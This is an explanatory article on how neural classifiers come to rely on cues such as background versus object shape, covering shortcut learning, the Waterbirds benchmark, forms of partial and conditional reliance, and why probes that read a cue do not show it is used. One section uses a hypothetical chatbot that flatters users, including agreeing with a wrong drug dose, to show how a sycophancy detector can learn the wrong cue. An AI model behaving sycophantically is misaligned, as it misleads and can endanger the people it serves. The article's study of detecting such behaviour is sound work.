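# Feature reliance in neural classifiers: full, partial and conditional dependence on cues

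## Cues, classifiers and training data that cannot tell cues apart

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as photographs into kinds of animal, chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, or chatbot replies into honest and flattering. Most classifiers are now neural networks. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples, and the sorting rule results from these adjustments rather than from anyone writing it down. Often, any one of several properties of the input would have been enough to match the labels. A network that labels photographs of cows correctly may depend on the shape of the animal, on the grass underneath it, on both, or on one of them only when the other is present. Feature reliance is the dependence of a network's answers on particular properties of the input. It is hard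 to define, and common ways of measuring it disagree.

### What a classifier computes

The input is a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel. The network transforms x in stages called layers, and a layer's outputs are its activations. The last layer turns the final activations into one score per category, called a logit, and the predicted label is the category with the highest logit. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) split the network at a chosen layer into an encoder, which computes the activations z from x, and a readout, which computes a score s(z), such as one logit, from z. In their experiments with photographs of birds, z is a list of 384 numbers. The split is useful because z may carry information that doesn't affect s(z).

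Standard training (empirical risk minimisation) searches for the parameters with the lowest average error on the training examples. Developers then check the network on held-out examples from the same source. At both stages, the error depends only on the network's answers, so two networks that give the same answers get the same score even if they use different cues.

### Cues, predictivity and availability

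A cue, or feature, is a property of the input that could help to predict the label, such as an object's shape, its texture, the background, or the presence of the word "never" in a sentence. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines a feature more exactly, as a function of the input that takes as many values as there are classes. In Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green, one cue is the colour (0 for red, 1 for green) and another is the digit (0 for below five, 1 for five or above). The definition is strict, since most real properties have more than two values, but it makes every cue directly comparable to the label. Because a cue is defined by the input alone, a given network need not compute it.

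Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a network might end up depending on a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label. For labels −1 and +1 and a cue with a numerical value c, they define it as

ρ = Pr(y = sign(c)),

the probability that the sign of the cue matches the label. At 0.5 the cue is useless, and at 1 it is infallible. In their synthetic data c follows a bell curve of unit spread, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other, so that predictivity rises with μ (a μ of about 1.28 gives 0.9). Predictivity belongs to a body of data. The same kind of background can have a predictivity of 0.95 in one collection of photographs and 0.5 in the next.

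Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. Hermann and colleagues vary it in two ways. Amplification multiplies the cue's contribution to the input by a constant, much as enlarging an object gives it more pixels. Nesting first passes the cue through random nonlinear layers, so the network has to undo the scrambling before it can use the cue. In one of their experiments, each image contained a circle and a square, and each object's colour partly predicted the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the larger object more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even when that object's colour was the less reliable predictor.

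Nobody sets availability by hand in natural photographs, so Hermann and colleagues infer it. If a network depends on the background more than the background's predictivity warrants, they conclude that the background is more available. On its own, this inference is nearly circular, because "availability" is then just a name for the extra dependence. Their manipulations make it less circular by changing the images directly. Enlarging the bird in a photograph, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on images whose background pointed to the wrong label.

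### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails to predict it later. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the usual reference, illustrates the idea with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three also work on new pictures from the same source, so testing on such pictures cannot show which one the network learned. When the experimenters moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because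 its design makes its output independent of an object's location.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a less artificial case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

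The word "shortcut" has no settled definition, as Li and colleagues point out. Some researchers define a shortcut by its failure under changed conditions, others by its lack of a causal link to the label, and others by its fragility under adversarial changes to the input. A cue can meet one definition and not another. Grass does not make an animal a cow, so it is a shortcut everywhere by the causal definition, but it never fails for a farmer who only photographs the herd at pasture. Li and colleagues' own definition depends on the model. One cue is a shortcut relative to another if the model separates pairs of inputs that differ in the first cue but agree in the second more readily than pairs that agree in the first but differ in the second, after a correction for pairs whose labels really differ. For questions about reliance, the definition based on failure under changed conditions is more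 convenient because it does not refer to the model. Whether a cue is a shortcut then depends on two bodies of data, and whether a particular network depends on that cue is a separate question.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the most familiar test case, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and "landbird" for all other birds. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The bird and the background are two cues with two values each, which gives four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water.

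In the training set, 95% of each type of bird appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The validation and test sets split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever of the four groups the classifier does worst. A classifier that used only the background would be right about every bird on its usual background and wrong about every other. It would score 0% in its worst group but 95% on average, because Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training data when they report average test accuracy. The ResNet-50 they trained in the standard way reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group, so it did not rely on the background alone. It had also fitted every training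 image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A network can fit a handful of counterexamples one by one, so having them in the training set does not guarantee that it will learn the general rule.

Researchers still use the benchmark, with amendments. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on the original set, on a version with corrected labels, and on a version with a shifted mix of species inside the minority group. Most of the competing methods had considerably lower worst-group accuracy on the shifted version, so a score measured on one make-up of the group may not hold for another.

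### When every counterexample is gone

The 56 waterbirds on land in the training data are evidence that the labels do not describe the background, even if the network makes poor use of that evidence. Fel and colleagues removed it by building their own version of Waterbirds, in which all 2,066 training birds are on the matching background. Bird type and background are tied cues in this version, meaning that they always agree in the training data, so it is impossible to tell from the labels which one was meant.

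The usual remedies also fail when the training data has no images from the rare groups. One is to give these groups more weight in training. Another, which Sagawa and colleagues studied, is to minimise the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error. But an empty group contributes nothing to the error, whatever its weight. Fel and colleagues could still find out after training what a network had learned, because their test set includes each of 256 new birds on both backgrounds.

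Two cues, A and B, are enough to state the problem exactly. Each is either 0 or 1, and both always equal the label in the training data.

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A = 0** | label 0 | never seen |
| **A = 1** | never seen | label 1 |

Suppose that a classifier's answer depends only on these two cues, and write it as f(A, B). Its accuracy is the sum, over the four cells, of the probability of the cell times 1 if the answer there is correct and 0 if it is not:

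accuracy = Σ P(a, b) · 1[f(a, b) = correct label].

In data from the training distribution, the cells (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability zero, so f's outputs there do not affect its accuracy. Any classifier with f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1 scores 100%. Four functions meet this condition, because each of the other two cells can take either output. More data from the same source would not distinguish them, because every new example would fall in (0, 0) or (1, 1).

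Later inputs on which the cues disagree may barely affect a classifier's accuracy when they are rare. If they make up a share ε of later inputs and the classifier is perfect on the rest, its accuracy lies between 1 − ε and 1. When the cues disagree on one input in a hundred, a classifier that relies entirely on the wrong cue still scores 99%.

The training data do not determine which answer is correct in an open cell. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built image sets on this plan, some with several cues, and call them diagonal. A colour task and a shape task use the same images and label the off-diagonal ones differently but the diagonal ones identically, so a network trained on the diagonal has been trained equally for both. To see which cue the network picked up, the researchers score each cue by how often the network's answer equals that cue's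 value, averaged over all cells. In the two-cue example, a classifier that follows A alone scores 1 for A and 1/2 for B, since B agrees with A in half the cells.

The general name for this condition is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training procedure that can produce many distinct models with equivalent accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, and describes the resulting model as an arbitrary choice among them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar data cannot be used to pick the model that will do best on unfamiliar data.

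The choice of cue is arbitrary as far as the labels go, but it need not be random. Scimeca and colleagues trained three quite different kinds of network, ten times each from different random starting points, on simple shapes whose colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. Every kind of network relied most on colour. The makeup of the network and the availability of the cues can determine which cue it uses, regardless of which one the person who chose the labels intended.

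### Why it matters which cue was learned

Suppose a developer collects transcripts to train a detector for sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users when it should correct them. In these transcripts, the chatbot was sycophantic whenever the user was visibly seeking validation and honest otherwise. Let A be "the reply is sycophantic" and B be "the user seeks validation". The developer wants to detect A, but the transcripts contain only two of the four combinations of A and B: both true and both false.

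A detector that learned B will pass every test on held-out transcripts from this collection but make two kinds of error in service. If a user states a wrong drug dose in a businesslike tone and the chatbot agrees, the detector raises no flag, because the user was not asking for reassurance. If another user begs to hear that a business plan is sound and the chatbot honestly replies that it is not, the detector flags the reply. If half of the sycophantic replies in service go to users who are not seeking validation, the detector misses that half. A developer who then used the flags to retrain the chatbot would be penalising it for honesty towards the users most likely to want flattery. The collection contained no transcripts like these two examples, and a few of either kind would have exposed the problem before release.

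## The forms of reliance: one cue, several together, or one cue depending on another

The four rules that fit a pair of tied cues differ only where the cues disagree. Here A means "the bird has the shape of a waterbird", B means "the background is water", and 1 means the answer "waterbird".

| A | B | A alone | B alone | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
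| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is a landbird on water and the third is a waterbird on land. If the label is supposed to describe the bird, "A alone" gets both right and "B alone" gets both wrong. "A AND B" predicts "waterbird" only if shape and background both indicate it, so it fails on waterbirds on land. "A OR B" needs only one of them, so it fails on landbirds on water. Average accuracy over the four groups is 100% for "A alone", 50% for "B alone" and 75% for the other two rules. Worst-group accuracy is 0% for every rule except "A alone", so it does not distinguish a classifier that ignores the bird from one that uses both cues.

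### Pivotal cues

A cue is pivotal at an input if changing that cue alone would change the output. The term comes from voting, where a voter is pivotal if switching their vote would change the result. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) defines this formally for a Boolean function f, whose inputs and output each take two values. Cue i is pivotal at x if f(x) ≠ f(xⁱ), where xⁱ is x with its i-th cue flipped. The influence of cue i is the probability that it is pivotal at a randomly drawn input.

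Under "A alone", A is pivotal at all four inputs and B at none. Under AND, A is pivotal only where B = 1, because the output is 0 whenever B = 0. Under OR, A is pivotal only where B = 0.

The difference is easier to see if we start at (0, 0) and change one cue at a time until both are 1, with either A or B first. The output goes from 0 to 1, so it switches at exactly one of the two steps. In both orders, it switches when A changes under "A alone", at the second step under AND, and at the first step under OR.

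If all four inputs are equally likely, A has an influence of 1 under "A alone" and 1/2 under both AND and OR. Influence therefore cannot be used to distinguish a classifier that requires both cues from one that accepts either. Distinguishing them requires knowing on which inputs the cue is pivotal.

### Weighted sums with a threshold

The last step of a network usually adds up contributions. A graded version of the four rules gives each cue a weight and compares the total with a threshold t:

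s = w_A · A + w_B · B − t, with the answer 1 if s > 0.

The weights w_A = 0.7 and w_B = 0.4 can produce three different truth tables, depending on the threshold t. With t = 0.3, either cue is enough, so the answers follow OR. With t = 0.9, both cues are needed, so the answers follow AND. With t = 0.5, A is enough alone and B is not, so the answers follow A alone, even though adding or removing B still changes the score by 0.4.

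When cues vary in strength, a weighted sum allows trade-offs between them. A bird can outweigh a contrary background only if it is distinctive enough. Fel and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points that an intended cue and a shortcut each separate perfectly. Ordinary training produced a slanted boundary between the classes, so the predicted label depended on both cues.

When each cue is right only some of the time, the best classifier generally combines them. In one setting that Hermann and colleagues used, the cues have predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, and their noise has a correlation of 0.6. The textbook formula for the best linear boundary then gives the weaker cue about 40% of the weight of the stronger one. A classifier that ignored the weaker cue would make more errors on such data.

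### Definitions of the forms

The definitions below use yes-or-no cues. A, B and D are cues of the same kind, and C is a cue that describes the context.

| Form | Example of a rule | Where A is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Full reliance on A | A | everywhere |
| Partial: weighing | at least two of A, B and D | where B and D disagree |
| Partial: requiring all | A AND B | where B = 1 |
| Partial: accepting any | A OR B | where B = 0 |
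| Conditional: gate | A if C = 1, otherwise 0 | where C = 1 |
| Conditional: switch | A if C = 1, otherwise B | where C = 1 |
| Conditional: fallback | A if A is visible, otherwise B | where A is visible |

Full reliance means that one cue determines the output and no other cue is ever pivotal. The mathematical counterpart is a dictator function, which depends on a single input. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) notes that this input has an influence of 1. An influence of 1 is not enough to show full reliance, so the definition also requires that no other cue is pivotal. Under the rule "exactly one of A and B is present", for example, flipping either cue always changes the output, so both have an influence of 1, but neither determines the output alone.

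Reliance is partial when two or more cues are each pivotal on some inputs. It is conditional when the value or presence of one cue determines whether, or which, other cue is used. The two categories overlap, because every conditional rule in the table has at least two pivotal cues and is therefore also partial. AND and OR are also conditional in a weak sense, because B determines whether A is pivotal. "Conditional" is most informative for rules in which one cue's main effect is to select among the others.

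### Requiring all cues and accepting any

Minimal sufficient sets make the difference between AND and OR precise. A set of cues is sufficient at an input if holding those cues at their current values fixes the output, whatever values the other cues take. It is minimal if removing any cue from it makes it insufficient. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives this definition, used in logic-based work under the name "abductive explanation". At an input with A = B = 1, AND has one minimal sufficient set, {A, B}, while OR has two, {A} and {B}.

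The roles reverse at A = B = 0, where the absence of either cue is enough for an AND rule to answer 0, while an OR rule needs both to be absent. A classifier that requires two signs of disease to answer "ill" therefore answers "healthy" if either sign is missing. Researchers who claim that a model requires all its cues should specify which answer requires them.

Real image classifiers show both patterns, to varying degrees. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 photographs into 49 patches and blurred all but a few. They searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence in its original answer. They then deleted patches from these sets and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of that confidence.

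| Network | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-C2 (convolutional) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, with design elements from transformers) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |

Jiang and colleagues call the first pattern disjunctive. Any one of many small sets of patches is enough for the network to classify the image confidently, but confidence collapses when a set loses a patch, much like an OR over several ANDs. They call the second pattern compositional, because confidence falls gradually as patches are removed, as it would with a weighted sum. Set size explains part of the difference in the number of partly sufficient subsets, since a set of eight patches has four times as many subsets as a set of six. But ConvNeXt-T has small sets and still has thousands of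 partly sufficient subsets, so set size cannot explain the whole difference.

In their most telling comparison, Jiang and colleagues took a version of ConvNeXt-T with smaller filters and replaced layer normalisation, which rescales activations across all of a layer's channels, with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. The average set size barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.5 patches, but the number of smaller sets that kept half the confidence fell from 3,090 to 673. So a design choice unrelated to the labels can move a network away from weighing and towards AND and OR. These are averages over many images, and Jiang and colleagues stress that any of the networks can show either pattern on a particular image. A patch is also not a cue in the sense used here, because one patch can contain shape, colour and texture.

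A classifier that accepts any of several cues is harder to diagnose than one that requires them all. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built ten artificial detectors that each depended on two attributes. Five required both, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and five accepted either. An AI agent tried to discover the attributes by generating and editing images and comparing the detector's scores. It found both attributes in four of the five detectors that required both, and in one of the five that accepted either. The sample is too small for the exact rates to mean much, but a difference in this direction is expected. When wood alone is enough, the description "this detector responds to wooden benches" passes most tests, and removing the beach from a picture of a wooden bench doesn't change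 the score. The researchers suspect that the agent stopped looking once it had found one attribute.

### Switches and fallbacks

A switch uses one cue in one context and a different cue in another. For example, only A matters when C = 1, and only B matters when C = 0. Mathematicians call the function that remains after fixing some inputs a restriction, so the two restrictions made by fixing C show full reliance on different cues. When inputs are evenly distributed, a cue's overall influence is the average of its influences in these restrictions (*Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, 2020). For A this is the average of 1 and 0, or 1/2, which is also its influence under AND and OR, so A's overall influence can't distinguish a switch from those rules.

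Many such rules can fit training data in which A and B are tied. Suppose A and B remain tied while C, say whether it is day or night, varies freely. A classifier can follow any of the original four rules by day and any of the four by night, and all sixteen combinations fit the data perfectly. In all but four of them, the classifier treats A and B differently by day and by night, and no training example would reveal this.

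A fallback is a switch whose selector is the visibility of the preferred cue. Fel and colleagues trained a readout for English springers, a breed of spaniel, to follow the rule "rely on the tongue when it is visible, otherwise on the ears". Their method penalises the logit's dependence on an attribute only in images where the network's activations indicate a given context. After training, heat maps of the image regions that contributed to the logit centred on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears when it was not. Masking parts of the image confirmed this pattern.

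This case is close to an OR. If a visible tongue were always enough for the springer label, "tongue, otherwise ears" would give the same labels as "tongue or ears". The two rules can differ when the visible cue can also indicate another label. For example, if A is visible and equals 0 while B = 1, a fallback gives 0 and an OR gives 1. The logits can also differ. While the tongue is in view, changing the ears has no effect on the logit under a strict fallback, but would still raise or lower it in a weighted sum.

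### Which cue is the gate?

Two entries in the table of forms have the same truth table. "A if C = 1, otherwise 0" is the same function as A AND C, and so is "C if A = 1, otherwise 0". If a classifier uses a bird's shape only when there is water in the picture, it also uses the water only when the bird has the right shape. Both descriptions are true, and testing yes-or-no answers on yes-or-no cues gives no reason to prefer one.

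Switches do not have this problem, because the truth table alone determines which cue is the selector. In "A if C = 1, otherwise B", fixing C always leaves a rule with one cue, while fixing A leaves a rule with two, either "B OR C" or "B AND NOT C".

For gates, graded outputs provide some further evidence. They can show whether there is any gating at all, as opposed to a weighted sum with a high threshold. The relevant quantity is the interaction,

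s(1, 1) − s(1, 0) − s(0, 1) + s(0, 0),

which measures how much the effect of one cue on the score changes when the other is present. It is zero for a weighted sum, where A always adds the same amount, and 1 for the product A · C. Both can produce the AND truth table once a threshold turns scores into labels.

The result depends on the scale of the score. Suppose that the logit for "waterbird" against "landbird" is −6 when cues A and C are both absent, and that each cue adds 4. The cues don't interact on the logit scale. On the probability scale, however, A adds about 12 percentage points when C is absent and 76 when C is present, so C appears to gate the effect of A.

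The interaction is also symmetric in A and C, so it does not show which cue is the gate. To find that out, one has to compare what each cue does alone. For example, the 130 models in the main benchmark of Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues combine an object detector with a test for an attribute. Each model returns the object score O if the attribute is present and (1 − α) · O if it is absent, where α is the discount.

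| | Attribute absent | Attribute present |
|---|---|---|
| **No object (O = 0)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Clear object (O = 1)** | 1 − α | 1 |

In the table, 0 stands for the low random score that the models return when they find no object. The interaction equals α. With α = 0.5, the object alone produces half the full score and the attribute alone produces 0. This asymmetry is a good reason to say that the attribute modifies the use of the object and not the reverse. The reason disappears as α approaches 1, because the score becomes a plain product of the two.

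Even in this simple program, the internal mechanism doesn't settle which cue depends on the other. The program runs the object detector first and runs the attribute detector only if the first detector finds the object, so the object gates the attribute in the order of computation. The researchers describe the attribute as modulating the object's score, which is also an accurate account of the same code.

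Some networks may treat the two cues identically. For example, a single unit that computes max(0, A + C − 1) outputs 1 when both cues are present and 0 otherwise. Other networks might compute a signal for A in an early layer and pass it on only when C is present. In those networks, it would be reasonable to call C the gate.

A cue with more than two values can also break the symmetry. Suppose a classifier names the species from the beak if the head is in view, and otherwise answers "unknown". The visibility of the head is the gate, because it determines whether the beak matters. When the head is in view, the beak determines which species the classifier names.

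Predicting the labels of a classifier with two yes-or-no cues doesn't require deciding which cue is the gate, and the most accurate description is "it requires both A and C". People still tend to say that the classifier uses the rarer or more interesting cue and to call the common one a condition, just as they blame a fire on the match and not on the oxygen. This choice reflects how often each cue varies and what the speaker cares about. The distinction matters for the network itself only if someone plans to intervene inside it or extend the rule to new cue values.

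### Why "used" or "not used" is too coarse

A logit generally varies continuously with the pixels. Replacing a forest with a lake in a photograph will almost always shift the logit, even if only slightly, and on some borderline photograph that shift will change the label. So if a network counts as using a cue whenever changing that cue changes the label on at least one image, almost every network uses almost every cue.

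Majority voting shows the problem with a yes-or-no definition of use. Every voter is pivotal in some possible vote, so the definition would list them all as "used" and give each the same entry as a dictator, who decides every vote. *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) gives the probability that a particular one of n voters is pivotal as about √(2/(πn)) when everyone votes at random, which is 8% with 101 voters and 0.8% with 10,001. With 101 voters, nobody is pivotal in 84% of votes, because the majority is wider than one vote, and all 51 people on the winning side are pivotal in the other 16%.

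Reliance therefore has to be measured by degree, and influence is one such measure. Its definition needs a small change for cues with more than two values, since "flipping" a colour has no clear meaning. *Every decision tree has an influential variable* instead redraws the value at random, which requires choosing a distribution for the new values.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a model relies on a cue by replacing the cue's value with one from an unrelated example. Their "model reliance" is the model's expected error after this replacement, divided by its ordinary error. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the replacement doubles the error. They also compute the lowest and highest ratios among all models of a given type that predict about equally well, because such models can rely on different cues.

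For the four rules on tied data, the ratio is undefined because the ordinary error is zero, but the difference between the two errors still works. With evenly split labels, scrambling A raises the error by 1/2 under "A alone", by 1/4 under AND or OR, and by nothing under "B alone". However, any measure based on errors can miss a cue that is often pivotal, because the error stays the same if changing the cue corrects as many answers as it spoils.

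A single number for the degree of reliance also gives little information about its form. Hermann and colleagues test a classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of two cues, measure how closely its answers match each one-cue rule, and subtract one measurement from the other. A classifier would score zero whether it weighed the cues evenly, required both or accepted either.

The degree of reliance also depends on the population of inputs. If A and B are each present in a tenth of inputs, independently, A has an influence of 0.1 under AND and 0.9 under OR, although the two influences are equal when all inputs are equally likely. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) explicitly includes the probability distribution in its definition of influence. A claim of full reliance also needs a stated population, because a classifier may follow the bird's shape in every ordinary photograph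 and still depend on the background when fog hides the bird.

Differences between populations are large in practice. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports how well a network's performance held up on each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when the experimenters suppressed one cue. The average score was 0.24 without local shape and 0.62 without texture, which indicates heavier reliance on local shape. The network relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the categories. Categories with unusually low reliance on local shape include zebra, corn and spider's web, so a finding that is true of ImageNet as a whole could be false of a collection of zebra photographs.

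Finally, a measure of reliance has to specify which output it concerns. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use the logit of the predicted category and count a cue as evidence if removing it lowers that logit, even if the label stays the same. Because tiny drops are very common, they keep only cases above a relevance threshold, which the researcher has to choose. Their measure also uses only one logit, whereas the label depends on differences between logits. If removing a cue lowered every logit by the same amount, the cue would count as evidence without affecting the label or the network's confidence in it. Measuring the top logit's lead over the runner-up avoids this problem.

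Whether to measure the label or the logit depends on the purpose. Suppose that for a photograph of a waterbird, the waterbird logit exceeds the landbird logit by 7 on a water background and by 2.5 on land. The label stays the same, so the background is not pivotal for this bird when the output is the label. The same shift of 4.5 would change the label of a less distinctive bird whose lead on water is only 3. Labels are therefore the right measure for counting the mistakes the background causes in a given collection, while logits are more informative for anticipating mistakes on harder photographs, because they show the dependence before any label changes.

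## Holding information about a cue versus using it

A logit can depend on a cue only if the cue affects the activations behind that logit. But finding information about the cue in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it, because a network can carry that information all the way to its last layer even if it affects none of the network's answers.

### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a cue from another network's activations. To test a bird classifier for the background, a researcher freezes the classifier, runs photographs through it, and records the activations z at one layer together with the true background of each photograph. The researcher then fits a probe to these pairs, most often a linear one,

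g(z) = ⟨v, z⟩ + b,

where ⟨v, z⟩ is the sum of the activations weighted by the numbers in v. Geometrically, v is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far z lies along it. If g separates water from land on new photographs, the layer encodes the background.

The choice of v does not depend on the classifier's readout. Suppose a layer has two activations, z₁ = A for the bird's shape and z₂ = B for the background, and the readout is s(z) = z₁. A probe that reads z₂ always identifies the background correctly, yet changing z₂ never changes the score. More generally, if the readout is linear, s(z) = ⟨w, z⟩ + c, then moving the activations along v changes the score in proportion to ⟨w, v⟩. For linear readouts, Fel and colleagues prove that all the measures of reliance they consider are zero exactly when ⟨w, v⟩ = 0, as long as the activations vary along v.

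Even this check can mislead if v comes from a probe. Let z₁ = B + N and z₂ = N, where N is unrelated variation such as the brightness of the photograph. The best probe recovers B exactly by subtracting z₂ from z₁, so its direction is (1, −1). But changing the background moves the activations along (1, 0), because only z₁ contains B. Moving along the probe's direction leaves the readout s = z₁ + z₂ unchanged, even though its score rises by 1 when B goes from 0 to 1. The same movement changes the readout s = z₂, which ignores the background. Fel and colleagues therefore prefer the difference of means, which is the average activation with the cue minus the average without it. On Waterbirds, it worked better for reducing reliance than the probes they tried.

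Several probes can also reach the same accuracy along different directions, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, so accuracy doesn't identify the direction that the model uses, if it uses any. The remedy proposed there is to change the activations along a candidate direction and see whether the output changes. (That paper reserves "encodes" for information that the model uses, which is stricter than the sense here.)

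The type of probe matters too. *Pareto Probing* (2020) warns that an overly complex probe may learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the layer. For example, a probe as powerful as an image classifier could find the background in the raw pixels, and by that standard the input "encodes" every visible cue. One safeguard is to subtract the probe's accuracy on a control version of the task from its accuracy on the real task, as Hewitt and Liang do. A claim about encoding should at least specify the layer and the kind of probe.

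### Early evidence

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, distinguished the features a model uses from those it represents. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour while the other two properties varied independently of the label. After training, linear probes read the irrelevant properties less accurately than in an untrained network, but still better than chance. A linear probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet, so the readability of colour cannot be evidence that training taught a network to use it.

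Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found a similar result for text in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to classify whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. One training set contained only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted the tense of new sentences from one network trained on this set with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For the same kind of network trained on equally many ordinary pairs, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%.

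Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which carried over patterns from earlier training on other text. For networks of this kind trained on ordinary pairs, starting with random word vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance.

The experiment by Ravichander and colleagues is slightly weaker than it looks, because training a network only on past-tense sentences neither rewards using tense nor penalises it. The network's answers might still change on a present-tense sentence. The experiment did establish that a probe's accuracy does not track how useful a property was in training. Finding out whether a network uses a property requires changing the information about it and watching the output. In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed such a test, amnesic probing, in which they removed a property from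 a model's activations and checked whether its behaviour changed.

### When a probe fails

A failed probe doesn't show that the cue is absent or unused either. Suppose that an activation z is −1 or +1 when the background is land, and −3 or +3 when it is water, with both signs equally likely. Probes are often scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every linear probe on z has an AUROC of 0.5, because +3 is above both land values and −3 is below both. But a readout with two units can compute max(0, z) + max(0, −z), which equals |z|. This is 1 for land and 3 for water, so the readout can identify the background without error.

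Real networks can contain such codes. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, a cue-erasure method, to a middle layer of the vision network DINOv2 to equalise the average activations for water and land backgrounds. At that layer, a newly fitted linear probe then reached an AUROC of only 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later, because the activations for the two backgrounds still varied differently around their averages, and the following layers turned this difference back into a linear one.

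A direction can also have a large effect on a model but reveal little about a particular property. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, with 250 navigation problems and 250 Boolean ones. At one layer, intervening along a certain direction had a far stronger effect than intervening along any of 100 random directions of the same length. Yet a probe restricted to this direction identified the type of problem correctly only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions and 100% for a probe on the full activations. The direction may control something other than the type of problem, which would explain the low accuracy. A researcher who ranked directions by how well they revealed the type of problem would have discarded the one with the strongest effect.

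### Reducing reliance while the cue stays readable

The version of Waterbirds in which bird and background are tied cues gives a direct test of whether a model can encode a cue without relying on it. Fel and colleagues showed DINOv2 each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference between the two sets of activations to get a background direction v. They then trained the model on the tied data to minimise the usual error plus a multiple of ν², where ν measures how strongly the score depends on v. This method adds information that the training labels lack, because the pairs break the tie between bird and background, even without bird labels, and the researchers chose the background as the cue to suppress.

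In the simplest variant, the encoder was frozen and only the readout was trained. The penalties brought worst-group accuracy close to that of a network trained on balanced data. Because the encoder couldn't change, a probe on z would decode the background equally well before and after training. The readout had largely stopped using the background information, even though z still contained it.

When all of DINOv2's parameters could change, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, and the penalties at the last layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%. They differed in what happened to the background information:

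- Under three penalties, the original background direction still detected the background almost perfectly. Gradient penalises the rate at which the score changes along v, SmoothGrad averages this rate over randomly disturbed activations, and Noise penalises the change in score after a random step along v.
- Under the most accurate penalties, detection along the original direction fell towards chance, and a newly fitted nonlinear probe failed as well.

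The formulas help to explain the split. The Gradient penalty uses

ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩,

where ∇s(z) contains the rate of change of the score with respect to each activation. This is zero only if the readout stops responding to movement along v. The penalty called Gradient × Input uses

ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩ · ⟨z, v⟩,

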